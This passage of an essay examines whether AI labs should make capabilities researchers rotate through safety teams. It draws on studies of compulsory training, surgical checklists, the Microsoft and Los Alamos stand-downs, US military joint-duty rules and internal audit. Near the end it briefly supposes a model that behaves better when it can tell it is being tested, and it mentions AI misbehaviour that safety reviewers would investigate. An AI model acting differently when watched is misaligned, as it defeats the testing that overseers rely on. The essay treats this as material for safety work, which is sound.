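Making training compulsory may also lead people to think it matters. In 1991 Timothy Baldwin and Richard Magjuka reported a study of engineers whose employer had sent them on training. According to *Factors That Influence Training Effectiveness* (Tannenbaum, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 1993), engineers who saw the training as mandatory reported a greater intention to use it than those who saw it as voluntary. Engineers who had received information about the course in advance also reported a greater intention to use it. This is probably because staff know their managers' time is limited and infer that anything managers take the trouble to require is important.

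Baldwin and Magjuka studied engineers, who are a better comparison for AI researchers than most groups in this literature. But they measured what the engineers said they intended to do, and people who believe a course is compulsory may also feel they should sound enthusiastic. The study also didn't show whether anyone worked differently a year later, which a lab would need to know.

Tsai and Tai tested the explanation more directly with 184 employees of 18 Taiwanese banks, who were taking courses of five to seven days on banking and financial law. About 58% were required to attend. On the first day, they were slightly more motivated than the volunteers (the correlation between compulsion and motivation was 0.20). They also rated the course as more important, and once Tsai and Tai took that rating into account, the remaining effect of compulsion on motivation was no longer statistically significant.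 This fits the idea that people take compulsion as a sign that a course matters.

The effect is small, though, accounting for about 4% of the variation in motivation. The employees who had to attend were also more familiar with the material, so their banks may have sent people whose jobs required it. Several of the questions on importance were about personal benefits, including a better chance of promotion. A bank clerk can see how a course on financial law will help her career, but a capabilities researcher may think that six months away from model training will damage hers unless the lab also changes its promotion rules.

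Tsai and Tai also retell a story from a nuclear power plant, where two other researchers had developed a course on safety climate. The staff first treated it as a waste of time, but their motivation rose considerably when they discovered that they could not leave the site and that senior executives were coming to discuss the issues with them. This is only an anecdote from the people who developed the course, but the detail about the executives is plausible. If the person who decides on launches attends a lab's safety training, staff have reason to think it is for more than an attendance record.

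Other evidence suggests that people may respond to their leaders' voluntary support rather than to the order itself. *Signaling the importance of training* found that trainees gave training a higher priority when their leaders supported it in ways the organisation did not require, but not when the organisation required the support. At an AI lab, a manager's releasing her best researcher a month before a launch, without arguing, is probably a clearer sign that the rotation matters than the policy that obliges her to release somebody.

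#### Evidence that compulsion provokes resistance

The best-known evidence against compulsion comes from diversity training. Dobbin and Kalev's *Why Diversity Programs Fail* (2016) draws on about three decades of data from more than 800 US companies. Five years after companies introduced compulsory diversity training for managers, the proportion of white women, black men and Hispanic people in management had not improved. The share of black women had fallen by 9% on average, and the shares of Asian-American men and women by 4% to 5%. These are relative falls, so a 9% drop would take a group from 5% of managers to about 4.6%. Voluntary training was associated with gains for several groups.

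Trainers told Dobbin and Kalev that people often react to compulsory courses with anger, and some participants reported more hostility to other groups afterwards. People who choose to attend may instead conclude that, since they turned up, they must support the cause.

A great strength of this study is that it measured who became a manager several years later instead of relying on what trainees said at the end of the training. Its weakness is that companies chose their own policies. A company that has just lost a discrimination case may be both more likely to make training compulsory for its managers and less likely to promote women, whatever happens in the training. The outcome is also an indirect measure of the training's effect, because the make-up of management depends on hiring, retention and the local labour market as well as on attitudes.

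Diversity training differs from a safety rotation in other ways too. It usually lasts hours and asks people to reconsider how they treat others, which many hear as an accusation, whereas a rotation lasts months and gives the researcher technical work. But a lab could easily make a rotation feel like an accusation too. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) note that compliance departments often run diversity training, stress the risk of litigation and test trainees on the law, so everyone concludes that the company is afraid of being sued. If a lab announced compulsory rotations the week after a lawsuit and included a quiz on its public commitments, its researchers might well conclude the same.

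#### What kind of skill the training teaches

Some of the conflict between these results may come from treating very different kinds of training as one. De Jong, Jansen in de Wal and Cornelissen (2025), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Mandatory Training Participation*, surveyed people on 264 courses at the Dutch police academy and the institute that trains the Dutch judiciary. They separated hard skills, such as following a specific procedure, from soft skills, such as communicating better. Six weeks after the course, 728 people reported how far they had applied the training.

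People required to take hard-skill courses reported using more of what they learned than volunteers did, and felt more able to apply it and better supported in doing so. On soft-skill courses, volunteers scored higher on all three measures. De Jong and colleagues suggest that attendees often find the usefulness of a soft-skill course less clear, particularly when nobody has explained why they must attend.

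*The interplay between the level of voluntary participation and supervisor support* fits this pattern. Among 311 trainees at eight companies taking courses in open-ended skills such as leadership, those who attended more voluntarily were more motivated and used the training more.

The Dutch result is encouraging for a modest rotation. Isolating a test machine or reading a log of a model's actions is much closer to a hard skill than a soft one, and these seemed the most plausible gaps in researchers' knowledge. Telling a senior colleague that her launch should wait is a soft skill, and compulsion looks like a poor way to teach it. But the evidence is thin. People rated their own use of the training with a single question, fewer than a third of those invited answered it, and most courses lasted one or three days. Employees weren't randomly assigned to compulsory or voluntary training, so the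 two groups may have differed from the start.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also warn about who benefits from compulsory training. They pooled 29 studies with 4,729 trainees to examine how people's goals related to their later use of training. A desire to master the subject correlated with later use at 0.40 when training was voluntary and 0.18 when it was compulsory. A desire to avoid looking incompetent correlated with later use at −0.07 in voluntary training and −0.45 in compulsory training. They did not compare how much the voluntary and compulsory trainees used the training overall.

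The last figure rests on two studies with 342 people, so it could easily be wrong. If it is roughly right, it is a problem for mandatory postings, because they would make a capabilities researcher with ten years of success a beginner in front of junior colleagues. She could avoid looking foolish by choosing an easy project, finishing it neatly and not discussing it afterwards.

A partly voluntary scheme can also reduce motivation. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe another experiment, by Baldwin, Magjuka and a third colleague, in which some trainees named the course they wanted and then had to take a different one. These trainees were less motivated than those who had not been asked. A lab should therefore ask researchers which safety team they want to join only if it can usually give them their choice.

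The evidence does not show that compulsion by itself ruins or improves training. Tannenbaum and Yukl suggested in 1992 that compulsory attendance demoralises people where the organisation doesn't value training much, and signals importance where their earlier training was good. This was speculation at the time, but it fits most of what researchers have found since. A lab that regularly acts on its safety staff's advice could probably require rotations without much trouble, but at a lab that ignores its safety staff, researchers sent on rotation would see that advice being ignored.

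### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a rare case of a safety tool that seemed to work very well in a small group of volunteers and then did little when a whole health system adopted it. The operating team confirms its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm who the patient is and what they are about to do, and say what worries them about the operation.

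In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, Manila and a rural district of Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third.

Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to adopt the checklist and publicly report how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Neither deaths nor complications changed by a statistically significant amount.

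| Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight in the 2009 study | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| The four in high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| The four in poorer countries | 2.1% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 6.8% |
| 101 in Ontario (adjusted for risk) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The explanation that matters most for a rotation is that Ontario's surgical teams filled in the form without doing what it described. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, argued this in an editorial published with the study. Hospitals had reported almost perfect compliance, but Leape doubted those figures, and his doubts gave The Hospitalist the heading *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse who has to submit a completed checklist for every operation might tick all 19 items at once because the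 surgeon is already scrubbing.

The eight hospitals in the earlier study had much more help. Each had a local investigator leading the project, the support of its administrators, and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. Before the checklist was introduced, Haynes and colleagues told each local investigator where that hospital's care was weak. They then provided training and visited the hospitals. Staff could adjust the checklist to fit how they worked. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate about whether the checklist itself or the change in culture that came with it saved lives. If it was the change in culture, Ontario left out what worked when it required only the checklist, which was the easiest part to require.

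That reading may be right, but there are explanations that don't involve box-ticking. One is that Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain. In the 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% afterward. Most of the fall in deaths came from hospitals in poorer countries. In the four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant, and Ontario's rate started lower, at 0.71%.

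The 2009 study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and people who know they are being studied often take more care. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but staff without an observer still knew about the study. At one high-income hospital, staff completed all six tracked steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% and deaths from 1.0% to none. Nobody measured how well teams held their briefings, so better conversation among the team could explain the improvement, but so could extra attention or luck.

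The Ontario study could have missed a real benefit. Three months is a short time for surgeons to change how they talk to nurses, and the hospital records that Urbach and colleagues used probably miss many complications. The study found no significant effect on deaths, but its estimate was compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise in the odds. At Ontario's scale, a 20% fall would mean about 150 fewer deaths in three months. The range does rule out anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

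The two studies give a lab two good reasons for caution, though they don't prove that compulsion turned a good tool into paperwork. First, the first ten researchers on a rotation will probably be volunteers with the best mentors and an executive's attention, so their results may be a poor guide to what happens when all 200 have to go. Second, the lab shouldn't rely on its own completion figures, because near-perfect compliance in Ontario came with almost no change in patient outcomes.

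### When a whole workforce had to stop

A rotation sends people into safety work a few at a time. Two organisations took the more drastic step of stopping the normal work of thousands of technical staff at once so that they could deal with security or safety. Microsoft did this in 2002, and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, did it in 2004. Leaders at both organisations made it compulsory.

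#### Microsoft's Windows security push

In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread rapidly through flaws in Microsoft's server software, and Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees to choose fixing security problems over adding features when they had to choose between them. Within weeks the company had stopped developing new Windows features and told about 8,500 engineers to look for security flaws.

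Michael Howard and Steve Lipner, two of the Microsoft security specialists involved, described the work in *Inside the Windows Security Push* (2003). Engineers first took training in secure design, coding and testing. Teams then worked out how an attacker might get into their parts of Windows, reviewed the code and tested it. Gates told customers in July 2002 that the company had expected this to take 30 days, but that it had taken nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million.

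The overrun is one of the better signs that Microsoft took the push seriously, because a company that only wanted to say it had reviewed its code could have stopped on day 30. Microsoft also shipped its next server system, Windows Server 2003, with several risky features turned off or not installed by default, including the web server that the worms had attacked.

Lipner later reported that Microsoft had issued 24 security bulletins rated critical or important for Windows Server 2003, about 60% fewer than the 62 for its predecessor, Windows 2000, over a comparable period after release. The count is Microsoft's own, and a bulletin can cover more than one flaw. Microsoft also kept improving its methods after the two-month push ended, so the push can't account for all of the drop. The review also missed flaws, including the one that the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003, which was present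 in Windows Server 2003 as well as in older versions. Still, this case offers far more evidence of changed designs than most accounts of compulsory safety work do.

#### The Los Alamos stand-down

In July 2004 Los Alamos reported that two computer disks holding classified data were missing. A week later a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Pete Nanos, a retired admiral, halted almost all work at the laboratory, which had roughly 12,000 workers. He blamed a culture of people who thought the rules did not apply to them, called some of them cowboys, and said he would fire as many people as it took. Managers then had to review each activity before it could restart. Low-risk work resumed fairly soon, but some of the most hazardous work did not resume until 2005.

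The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported in November 2005 that nobody knew what the stand-down had cost. The laboratory, which had not tracked the cost separately, estimated it at $121 million, while the agency that oversees the laboratory put it as high as $370 million.

Investigators eventually concluded that the missing disks had never existed, and that someone had created inventory labels for disks that nobody made. The stand-down was not pointless, since the student's injury was real and the reviews before restart listed hazards that needed fixing. But many scientists were furious. In *Physics Today* that December, Brad Lee Holian, a physicist at the laboratory, disputed that it had a cowboy culture and argued that its safety record compared well with those of similar laboratories. Other employees attacked Nanos on a public blog,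 often anonymously, and he left in May 2005.

#### What differed

Microsoft's engineers had real defects to find in code they knew well, and they could fix the ones they found. Los Alamos had real hazards too, but the order covered so many kinds of work that much of the reviewing must have dealt with work that posed little danger. A theorist who works at a desk, for example, has little to contribute to laser safety. The loss of the disks, which had alarmed everyone most, also turned out to be a clerical error, which cannot have helped anyone who was trying to take the exercise seriously.

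The power to delay had opposite effects at Microsoft and Los Alamos. At Microsoft, a flaw was a reason to delay a release until somebody fixed it, and Windows Server 2003 did come out later than planned. At Los Alamos, all work had already stopped, and scientists had to satisfy their managers before they could restart. That gave them a reason to produce whatever paperwork would reopen the laboratory soonest, because a researcher who found a new problem would have kept her own experiment shut down.

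Gates also showed his staff more respect than Nanos did. He blamed insecure software on the company's priorities, including his own, whereas Nanos blamed his staff for the problem at his own institution. People can probably do honest safety work for a boss who insults them, but they are less likely to volunteer the small, embarrassing mistakes that nobody else would notice, which are often the most useful information they have.

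Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. Microsoft also had angry customers, a single product and a result it could count, while Los Alamos was answering to Congress about a wide range of dangers. Scientists may have resented Nanos's tone mainly because the disks did not exist. Neither case was a rotation, since people reviewed their existing work and nobody moved to another team.

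AI labs in late 2026 are in some ways closer to Microsoft's position. They have plenty of real misbehaviour to investigate, and capabilities researchers know the training methods that may have caused it. But a researcher on a posting may not be able to act on what she finds. Under OpenAI's alert duty, people are told to pause a run they can't show to be safe, so a finding has an immediate effect. If a posting produces only a report to a committee, a finding has no such effect unless the committee acts.

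### How a lab could recognise box-ticking

The simplest check is to ask what changed because of each completed posting. The answer should name something another person can look up, such as a test that now catches a failure it used to miss, a training task that a team withdrew, or a run that somebody stopped. "Raised awareness" doesn't count. Someone outside the programme should check a few of the answers with the people whose work supposedly changed, because a lab that counts changes will soon receive many trivial ones.

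The researcher's code changes can also show where her time went. If she made most of them during the posting in her old team's project, she was still working mainly for that team, even if the staff list placed her elsewhere. Her old manager may have kept asking her for small favours. Similarly, if nobody on the testing team has run her tests since the week she went back, they were probably an exercise for her benefit.

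Exemptions can reveal a lab's priorities. Suppose the lab grants 12 postponements in a year and 10 go to researchers on the model that is about to launch. Each may have a good reason, but together they show everyone that the lab puts deadlines ahead of safety when the two conflict. A record with no postponements and no late reports is not reassuring either, particularly in the months around a launch, because real investigations overrun, as Microsoft's did, and some fail.

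An AI model can now write a polished final report in minutes, so the report is weak evidence and it is better to talk to the researcher. Halfway through the rotation, a colleague could ask her what her current task is for and what result would make her recommend a delay. If she can't answer, the fault may not be hers, since Provan and colleagues met experienced safety professionals who couldn't state an objective either. Her supervisor should have to answer the same questions.

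A lab can also test both a researcher and her supervisor by adding a record of serious misbehaviour from an earlier model to the batch she is reading, without telling either of them. If she misses it, she needs more training or more time. If she reports it and her supervisor files the report without calling anyone, the lab has found box-ticking among its permanent staff, and sending them more researchers won't fix the problem.

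## Making promotion depend on the posting

A lab that worries about box-ticking could give researchers a selfish reason to want a good posting by making promotion depend on it. The US armed forces have tried this for 40 years. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, officers must serve in a "joint" job, one that serves several branches at once, or get a waiver before becoming a general or admiral. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2002), a review by Congress's spending watchdog, counted 9,146 of these jobs in 2001, most of them in regional commands, defence agencies and headquarters staffs.

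### Why Congress stepped in

Before the Act, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each trained officers in their own methods and kept their most talented people for their own key jobs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (2000), the services did not want to "waste" good officers on joint staffs, and officers often saw such an assignment as "career ending". Their view was reasonable, because their own service decided their promotions and rewarded work done inside it.

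The harm became obvious in the early 1980s, when the services had trouble communicating and working together during both the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran and the invasion of Grenada. In 1982 General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that the military's structure was inadequate. Almost all the other senior uniformed leaders opposed the reform that followed.

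An AI lab would have much the same problem if its best researchers avoided safety work because promotion panels mainly counted improvements to models. But Congress could impose a rule on services that didn't want it and couldn't repeal it. A lab's executives would be imposing the rule on their own organisation, and they could suspend it in the month before a launch.

### The terms, and how they loosened

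The current U.S. Code and the notes on its amendments show how the main terms have changed.

| Term | Under the 1986 Act | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum joint tour | 3.5 years, or 3 for generals and admirals | 2 years for everyone |
| Condition for becoming a general or admiral | A completed joint tour | Designation as a "joint qualified officer" |
| Promotion target for officers on the Joint Staff | At least the rate for officers at their own service's headquarters | The same |
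| Promotion target for officers in other joint jobs | At least their service's average rate | Applies only to joint qualified officers |
| Reports to Congress on promotion rates | At least every six months | Not required since 2014 |

Congress began shortening the tours within two years of passing the Act, cutting the minimum to three years for most officers and two for generals and admirals. In 2016 it reduced the minimum to two years for everyone. Officers can now also combine shorter periods of joint work, training and exercises into the equivalent of a full tour.

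Congress tightened one condition in 2001, deciding that future generals and admirals would normally need joint education as well as a joint tour. It later delayed the start date by a year. A new qualification system followed in October 2007, incorporating many of the recommendations that Harrell, Thie and colleagues had made to the Pentagon (*A Strategic Approach to Joint Officer Management*, 2009).

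The targets for promotion rates gave the services a reason to send good officers to joint jobs and to treat them fairly when they came back. If the Navy sent weak officers, too few of them would be promoted, and the Pentagon would have to explain the failure to Congress. The rule did not entitle anyone to promotion ahead of a better-qualified officer.

The Secretary of Defense can still waive the joint requirement for an individual. The U.S. Code's *Eligibility for consideration for promotion* lists five grounds, including medical, legal or religious work and scientific expertise with no joint equivalent. The broadest is "the good of the service". The Secretary cannot delegate a waiver on that ground, and an officer promoted under it must take a joint job as her first assignment in her new rank, so the waiver only postpones the posting. It would be sensible for a lab to attach the same condition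 when it excuses a researcher because of a launch.

### Whether better officers went

GAO checked how often the services met the promotion targets, looking separately at each rank in each service in each year.

| Officers | Targets met, 1988–1994 | Targets met, 1995–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| On the Joint Staff | 63% | 92% |
| Designated joint specialists | 50% | 74% |
| In other joint jobs | 50% | 71% |

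These figures suggest that joint duty stopped being a dead end for most officers. The improvement was largest on the Joint Staff, which works for the chairman and is close to power, and smaller in the scattered commands and agencies. Promotion to colonel, or captain in the Navy, remained a weak point. For officers in joint jobs outside the Joint Staff, the Navy missed the target at that rank in all 14 years, and the Army met it only twice.

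Officers' views were fairly positive too. GAO surveyed 557 officers in joint jobs, and 70% said the assignment had helped their careers at least moderately. Army, Air Force and Marine officers most often named broader experience as the greatest attraction, while Navy officers most often named promotion and professional development. In every service, the most common complaint was time away from the officer's own service. The sample was not random, and it excluded officers who had avoided joint duty.

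However, promotion rates are hard to interpret as a measure of quality. A rise could mean that the services sent better officers, or that promotion boards favored the same sort of officer more because Congress was watching. The services could also raise their rates by choosing which officers to count. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had been selective in naming joint specialists because of the promotion targets, and about 2,700 officers who met the requirements had not received the designation.

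The targets sometimes kept out the right person. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a lieutenant colonel who has spent a career studying Russia. He might be ideal for the Russia desk on the Joint Staff but have little chance of becoming a colonel, so a service that needs to protect its promotion rate will send someone else. A lab could repeat this mistake by filling its safety postings with future executives and turning away an unambitious engineer who is very good at finding loopholes in training tasks.

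The tracking became a burden, with more than 40 categories of promotion to compare. *How Many Can Be Joint?*, a 1996 study by Harrell, Schank and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, concluded that the comparisons were complicated and did not necessarily measure what the Act was meant to achieve.

### Who found a way round it

In 1995, 49% of officers selected for general or admiral received a waiver instead of completing the normal joint tour. That share fell to 20% by 1999, then rose to about one in four in 2001. The Pentagon objected, with some justification, that the 2001 figure was misleading because many waivers go to people such as doctors and chaplains. Good-of-the-service waivers, the type most likely to go to future commanders who had skipped the joint tour, accounted for 11% of these promotions from 1989 to 2001, and only about 5% in the two years after the Secretary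 of Defense capped them at 10%.

Some services used that waiver far more than others. From 1995 to 2000, the Marine Corps relied on it for 19% of its promotions to brigadier general and the Army for 17%, while the Air Force used it once. The Congressional Research Service found that the services could still groom their favourite officers without joint experience until their selection as generals, and that this group usually included "the very best of the best". If a lab's most admired researcher reaches the top without doing a posting, her colleagues will conclude that postings matter little.

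### Whether the services cooperated better

Most experts think they did. The Congressional Research Service, citing a ten-year retrospective published by the National Defense University, reports a widespread belief that the Act led to better-coordinated operations. RAND's *Framing a Strategic Approach for Joint Officer Management* cites successes in Iraq, Bosnia and Afghanistan as evidence of what a joint force can do, but it also calls for a more strategic approach to educating, assigning and promoting officers.

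But the rotation rule was one part of a large reform. The Act also strengthened the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave commanders in the field authority to match their responsibilities, and changed how the military set its budget priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30* (2016) singles out the clearer chain of command and better military advice to senior leaders as fundamental to how the Pentagon now works.

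The timing of the 1991 Gulf War, usually the first success people mention, also makes it poor evidence for the rotation rule. The war began little more than four years after the Act became law. An officer who started a three-year joint tour in 1987 would barely have had time to finish it, let alone rise to a senior command. Four years after the war, about half of new generals and admirals were still promoted through waivers. The new chain of command, by contrast, was already in place when the fighting started. Later operations are better evidence for the rotation, but by then the services had also had years of practice at fighting together, which would have taught them something under any promotion rules.

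The rule applied to every service, so there is no comparison group. GAO also found that the Pentagon had not kept basic records, such as how many joint jobs joint specialists had filled. After 16 years of compulsory rotation, the Pentagon knew a good deal about who had been promoted but very little about whether joint staffs did better work.

### A qualification that people collect

Many officers treated the joint tour as something to finish before they returned to their real careers. By 2000 only 29% of designated joint specialists had gone back to joint duty. Officers told GAO that they avoided the designation because it might bring more joint assignments and keep them away from their own service for too long. Carpenter (2011), in *The Joint Officer Professional Specialist*, argued that the Pentagon was losing expertise because it offered the people who had acquired it no proper career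 path.

A low rate of return isn't always a failure. Commanders of joint organisations often preferred officers with up-to-date knowledge of their own service, and those officers took their joint experience back to that service. A safety rotation is similarly meant to send researchers back to capabilities work with safety experience. The low rate is a greater problem for the joint staffs, which keep having to train newcomers. In 2001 joint specialists filled only 41% of the 808 jobs that the Pentagon considered most in need of them.

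Many officers also arrived unprepared. Only a third of officers in joint jobs in 2001 had completed both stages of joint education, partly because the second stage took three months and their new bosses would not release them for it. The Congressional Research Service describes an officer who reports to Hawaii in January, works for about 40 days, and then flies back to Virginia for a 12-week course while colleagues cover for her or her work goes undone. A lab should train people before the posting starts, especially if the posting lasts only six months.

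The complaint about box-ticking persists. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the military news site Task & Purpose in 2026 that officers can treat the existing requirements as a "box checking" exercise. The Pentagon was then designing a new assessment of analysis, communication and decision-making for officers seeking their first star, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that September (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star*). The assessment is too new to have produced results, but it is telling that the Pentagon now wants to test candidates directly.

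### Civilian intelligence agencies

The US intelligence agencies copied the idea after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when investigators criticised them for failing to share information. A 2004 law told the new Director of National Intelligence to encourage assignments across agencies and, as far as practical, to make them a condition of promotion to certain senior jobs. Under the programme that followed, a CIA civilian who wants to join the senior ranks normally needs at least a year of experience outside the CIA, such as at the National Security Agency.

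The civilian version is gentler than the military one. Military officers go where their service orders them, while intelligence staff usually apply for an advertised joint post. Joint duty is required only for promotion to executive rank, so an analyst who doesn't want that promotion can stay at her own agency for her whole career.

Requiring a safety posting for promotion may suit a lab better than ordering all its researchers to rotate. Suppose a lab with 200 capabilities researchers fills ten senior jobs a year and considers three candidates for each. About 30 people a year would need to have done a posting, compared with all 200 over time under a universal rule. The lab would concentrate its scarce mentors on people who will soon have authority over others. But this requirement would miss the influential researchers who don't want to manage anyone, and these could include some of the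 people who design the riskiest training runs.

When GAO reviewed the agencies' programme in 2012, it found that they lacked a strategic framework for managing it. GAO had made a similar complaint about the military's management of joint officers a decade earlier. Organisations seem to put off deciding what such assignments should achieve.

### Short commands in Vietnam

American officers in Vietnam usually served for a year, and the Army often gave a battalion commander only about six months of that in command before moving him to a staff job. It did this partly because command in combat was exhausting and partly because it wanted many officers to have the experience. But a combat command also helped an officer's career, and more officers wanted one than there were battalions to command. Critics called the practice "ticket-punching" because each officer seemed to leave as soon as he had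 learned the job.

In 1970, after the inquiry into the massacre at My Lai, the Army's chief of staff ordered a study of the officer corps' professional standards. The Army War College questioned several hundred officers, many of whom described a gap between the Army's ideals and the behaviour it rewarded. They complained of ambitious commanders who stayed briefly, feared any failure on their record and sent optimistic reports up the chain. Many officers believed the career system encouraged dishonesty, but the study did not compare battalions under short and long commands, so it cannot show how much harm the short tours did.

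The original Goldwater-Nichols tour of three and a half years avoided some of this, since an officer who stays that long has to live with the results of her early decisions. A six-month safety posting is much closer to the Vietnam pattern. The danger is smaller if the researcher works under an experienced tester who can catch her mistakes. It would be far greater if a lab let its rising stars lead a safety team for six months each, because a temporary leader who wants a clean record could easily leave an ambiguous test result to her successor.

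### Safety as an added duty

Career credit also fails when people have no time to earn it. For years the US military relied partly on service members who supported victims of sexual assault on top of their regular jobs. In 2021 an independent commission set up by the Secretary of Defense recommended replacing most of them with full-time specialists, with exceptions for places such as ships and isolated bases. The work demands skill and trust, and someone who does it part-time may lack experience and may answer to the same commander as the person accused.

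GAO found a related problem that year when it examined vehicle accidents in the Army and Marine Corps. Safety officers in ordinary units had trouble doing their safety work alongside their other duties, and GAO recommended that the services check whether units had enough people for it. Over ten years, the two services had reported 3,753 accidents outside combat, in which 123 service members died. The accidents had many causes, including inattentive drivers and poor supervision, so we can't say how many a full-time safety officer would have prevented.

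The infection-control nurses and student laboratory officers described earlier took on safety duties alongside their ordinary jobs, and both schemes at least appeared useful. Their duties were limited, and they could pass serious problems to a specialist. Added duties are more likely to fail when they are demanding and the organisation expects people to fit them into their spare time.

The danger for a lab is that the posting will be full-time only on paper. If a researcher still spends 60% of her week on her old team's training run, she does about ten weeks of safety work in a six-month posting. Making promotion depend on the posting could make this worse, because her old manager can offer her credit for completing it while keeping most of her working time.

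### What career credit can do

If promotion requires a posting, researchers who would never have volunteered will do one, and some of them will be among the lab's best. The requirement can also change who takes part in the lab's decisions. Suppose a lab replaces five of its 25 team managers each year and appoints only people who have done a posting. If the new managers stay, 15 of the 25 will have safety experience after three years, without the lab having sent any existing managers on postings.

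The status of a safety posting matters as well as the knowledge gained from it. Before 1986, an officer who joined a joint staff had reason to think her service did not value her. A capabilities researcher may see a safety posting the same way if the people who go are mostly those whose projects have failed. Once the last three research directors have all done one, it will look to her like a step up. The permanent safety staff may benefit too, because colleagues who once ignored their requests will know that a future boss could be working on the safety team.

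A minimum requirement gives people no reason to do more than the minimum. If every candidate for a senior job has completed a posting, having done one can't help a candidate beat the others, so each does best to put as little effort into it as possible. A lab could avoid this by rewarding the quality of the work, but then someone has to judge it, and ambitious people will soon learn to produce what the judges like.

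The prospect of promotion gives researchers a reason to look as if they care about safety, but it won't make them care. Some will come to care because of what they see during the posting. Incentives can still produce good behavior without concern for safety when other people can see the result. Google's developers fixed bugs to avoid being woken at night, and a server that keeps failing is hard to hide. But a researcher who notices something odd in a transcript at the end of a long day may be the only person who will ever know about it. Whether she reports it depends on how much she cares and on what she expects to happen if she does.

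### A lab that promotes people for model results

Suppose a promotion panel looks at what each researcher has done to improve models over the past two years. Someone who spent six of those months on a posting has 18 months of results to show, while her rival has 24. To match him, she would have to achieve a third more per month. Telling the panel to "value safety experience" would probably not close a gap that large.

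The lab could leave the posting out of the calculation and judge her on the remaining 18 months. This removes most of the penalty but gives her no credit for excellent safety work. To reward that work, the panel would need her safety supervisors to explain what it changed. Even then, she might go easy on the managers who will later decide her promotion, a familiar worry about auditors who hope to move into management.

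A lab could copy the military's promotion targets, but too few researchers would return from postings each year for the targets to work well. If 40 return in a year and the lab normally promotes 20% of its researchers, it would expect to promote eight of them. A perfectly fair panel would still have about a one in six chance of promoting five or fewer. A low figure in one year would therefore be weak evidence that the panel was unfair, and by the time the lab had several years of figures, researchers would already have decided whether a posting harms a career.

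Reviewing individual cases is more practical. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* notes that when a military promotion board considers officers with joint experience, its report also goes to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A lab's head of safety could similarly review the promotion list before it was final and ask why a researcher who did well on her posting was not on it. This would help only if the head of safety had enough standing to get an answer.

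Promotion is also a weaker incentive at an AI lab than in the armed forces. Only the US Army can promote one of its colonels to general. A capabilities researcher who dislikes the rule can take a more senior job at a rival that doesn't have it, and the researchers most able to do so are the ones the lab least wants to lose. Others are already as senior as they want to be, and the chance to work on an interesting safety problem with a good mentor would probably motivate them more than a title.

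## What temporary staff do to the independence of safety work

A researcher on a six-month safety rotation knows when she will return to her old team and who will manage her there. Suppose that in her fifth month she finds that a new model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, and that the likely cause is a set of training tasks her old team built. If she reports this, her old manager may have to retrain the model and miss a launch date, and a few weeks later he will decide which projects she gets. She could easily persuade herself that the evidence is thin and that someone else should repeat the test next quarter.

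Safety work is independent to the extent that the people doing it can reach and report unwelcome findings without harming their own prospects. A permanent tester works for the same company as the team she tests and may own shares in it, so she is not completely independent, but that team does not control her next job. Nobody appears to have measured how much that difference matters at an AI lab, but researchers have studied a similar conflict of interest in corporate internal audit, which many companies deliberately staff with people who will soon move to other work.

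### Internal audit as a training ground

An internal audit department checks whether a company's safeguards work, such as the rules on who may approve a large payment. Its members are employees, but the department reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that boards want a second account from auditors because outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them only what they want to hear.

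Many of these auditors are in the job temporarily. *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function as a Management Training* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011) reports that more than half of companies with an internal audit department either hire auditors to move them into management or send existing employees through the department briefly before promoting them. Other estimates range from 23% to 65%, according to surveys reviewed in *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management* (Eller, 2014). Some companies assign operations managers to audit for three to five years and then return them to a higher post, which closely resembles a safety rotation followed by a promotion.

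Companies move auditors into management for much the same reasons a lab would rotate researchers through safety work. Auditors see how different departments work and learn what good controls look like, while senior managers get a chance to judge them. The prospect of a management job also makes audit posts more attractive to experienced applicants.

Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, described the drawback in a hypothetical case that Eller quotes. An auditor on rotation will move to a business unit in a year. She has just audited the unit she most wants to join, and some of her findings are critical. Chambers asked whether she would report them or withhold them.

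A researcher on a safety posting has one advantage over this auditor, because she can return to her old job without having to impress anyone. But once she does, she will certainly be working with the people she has criticised, and some of them are probably her friends.

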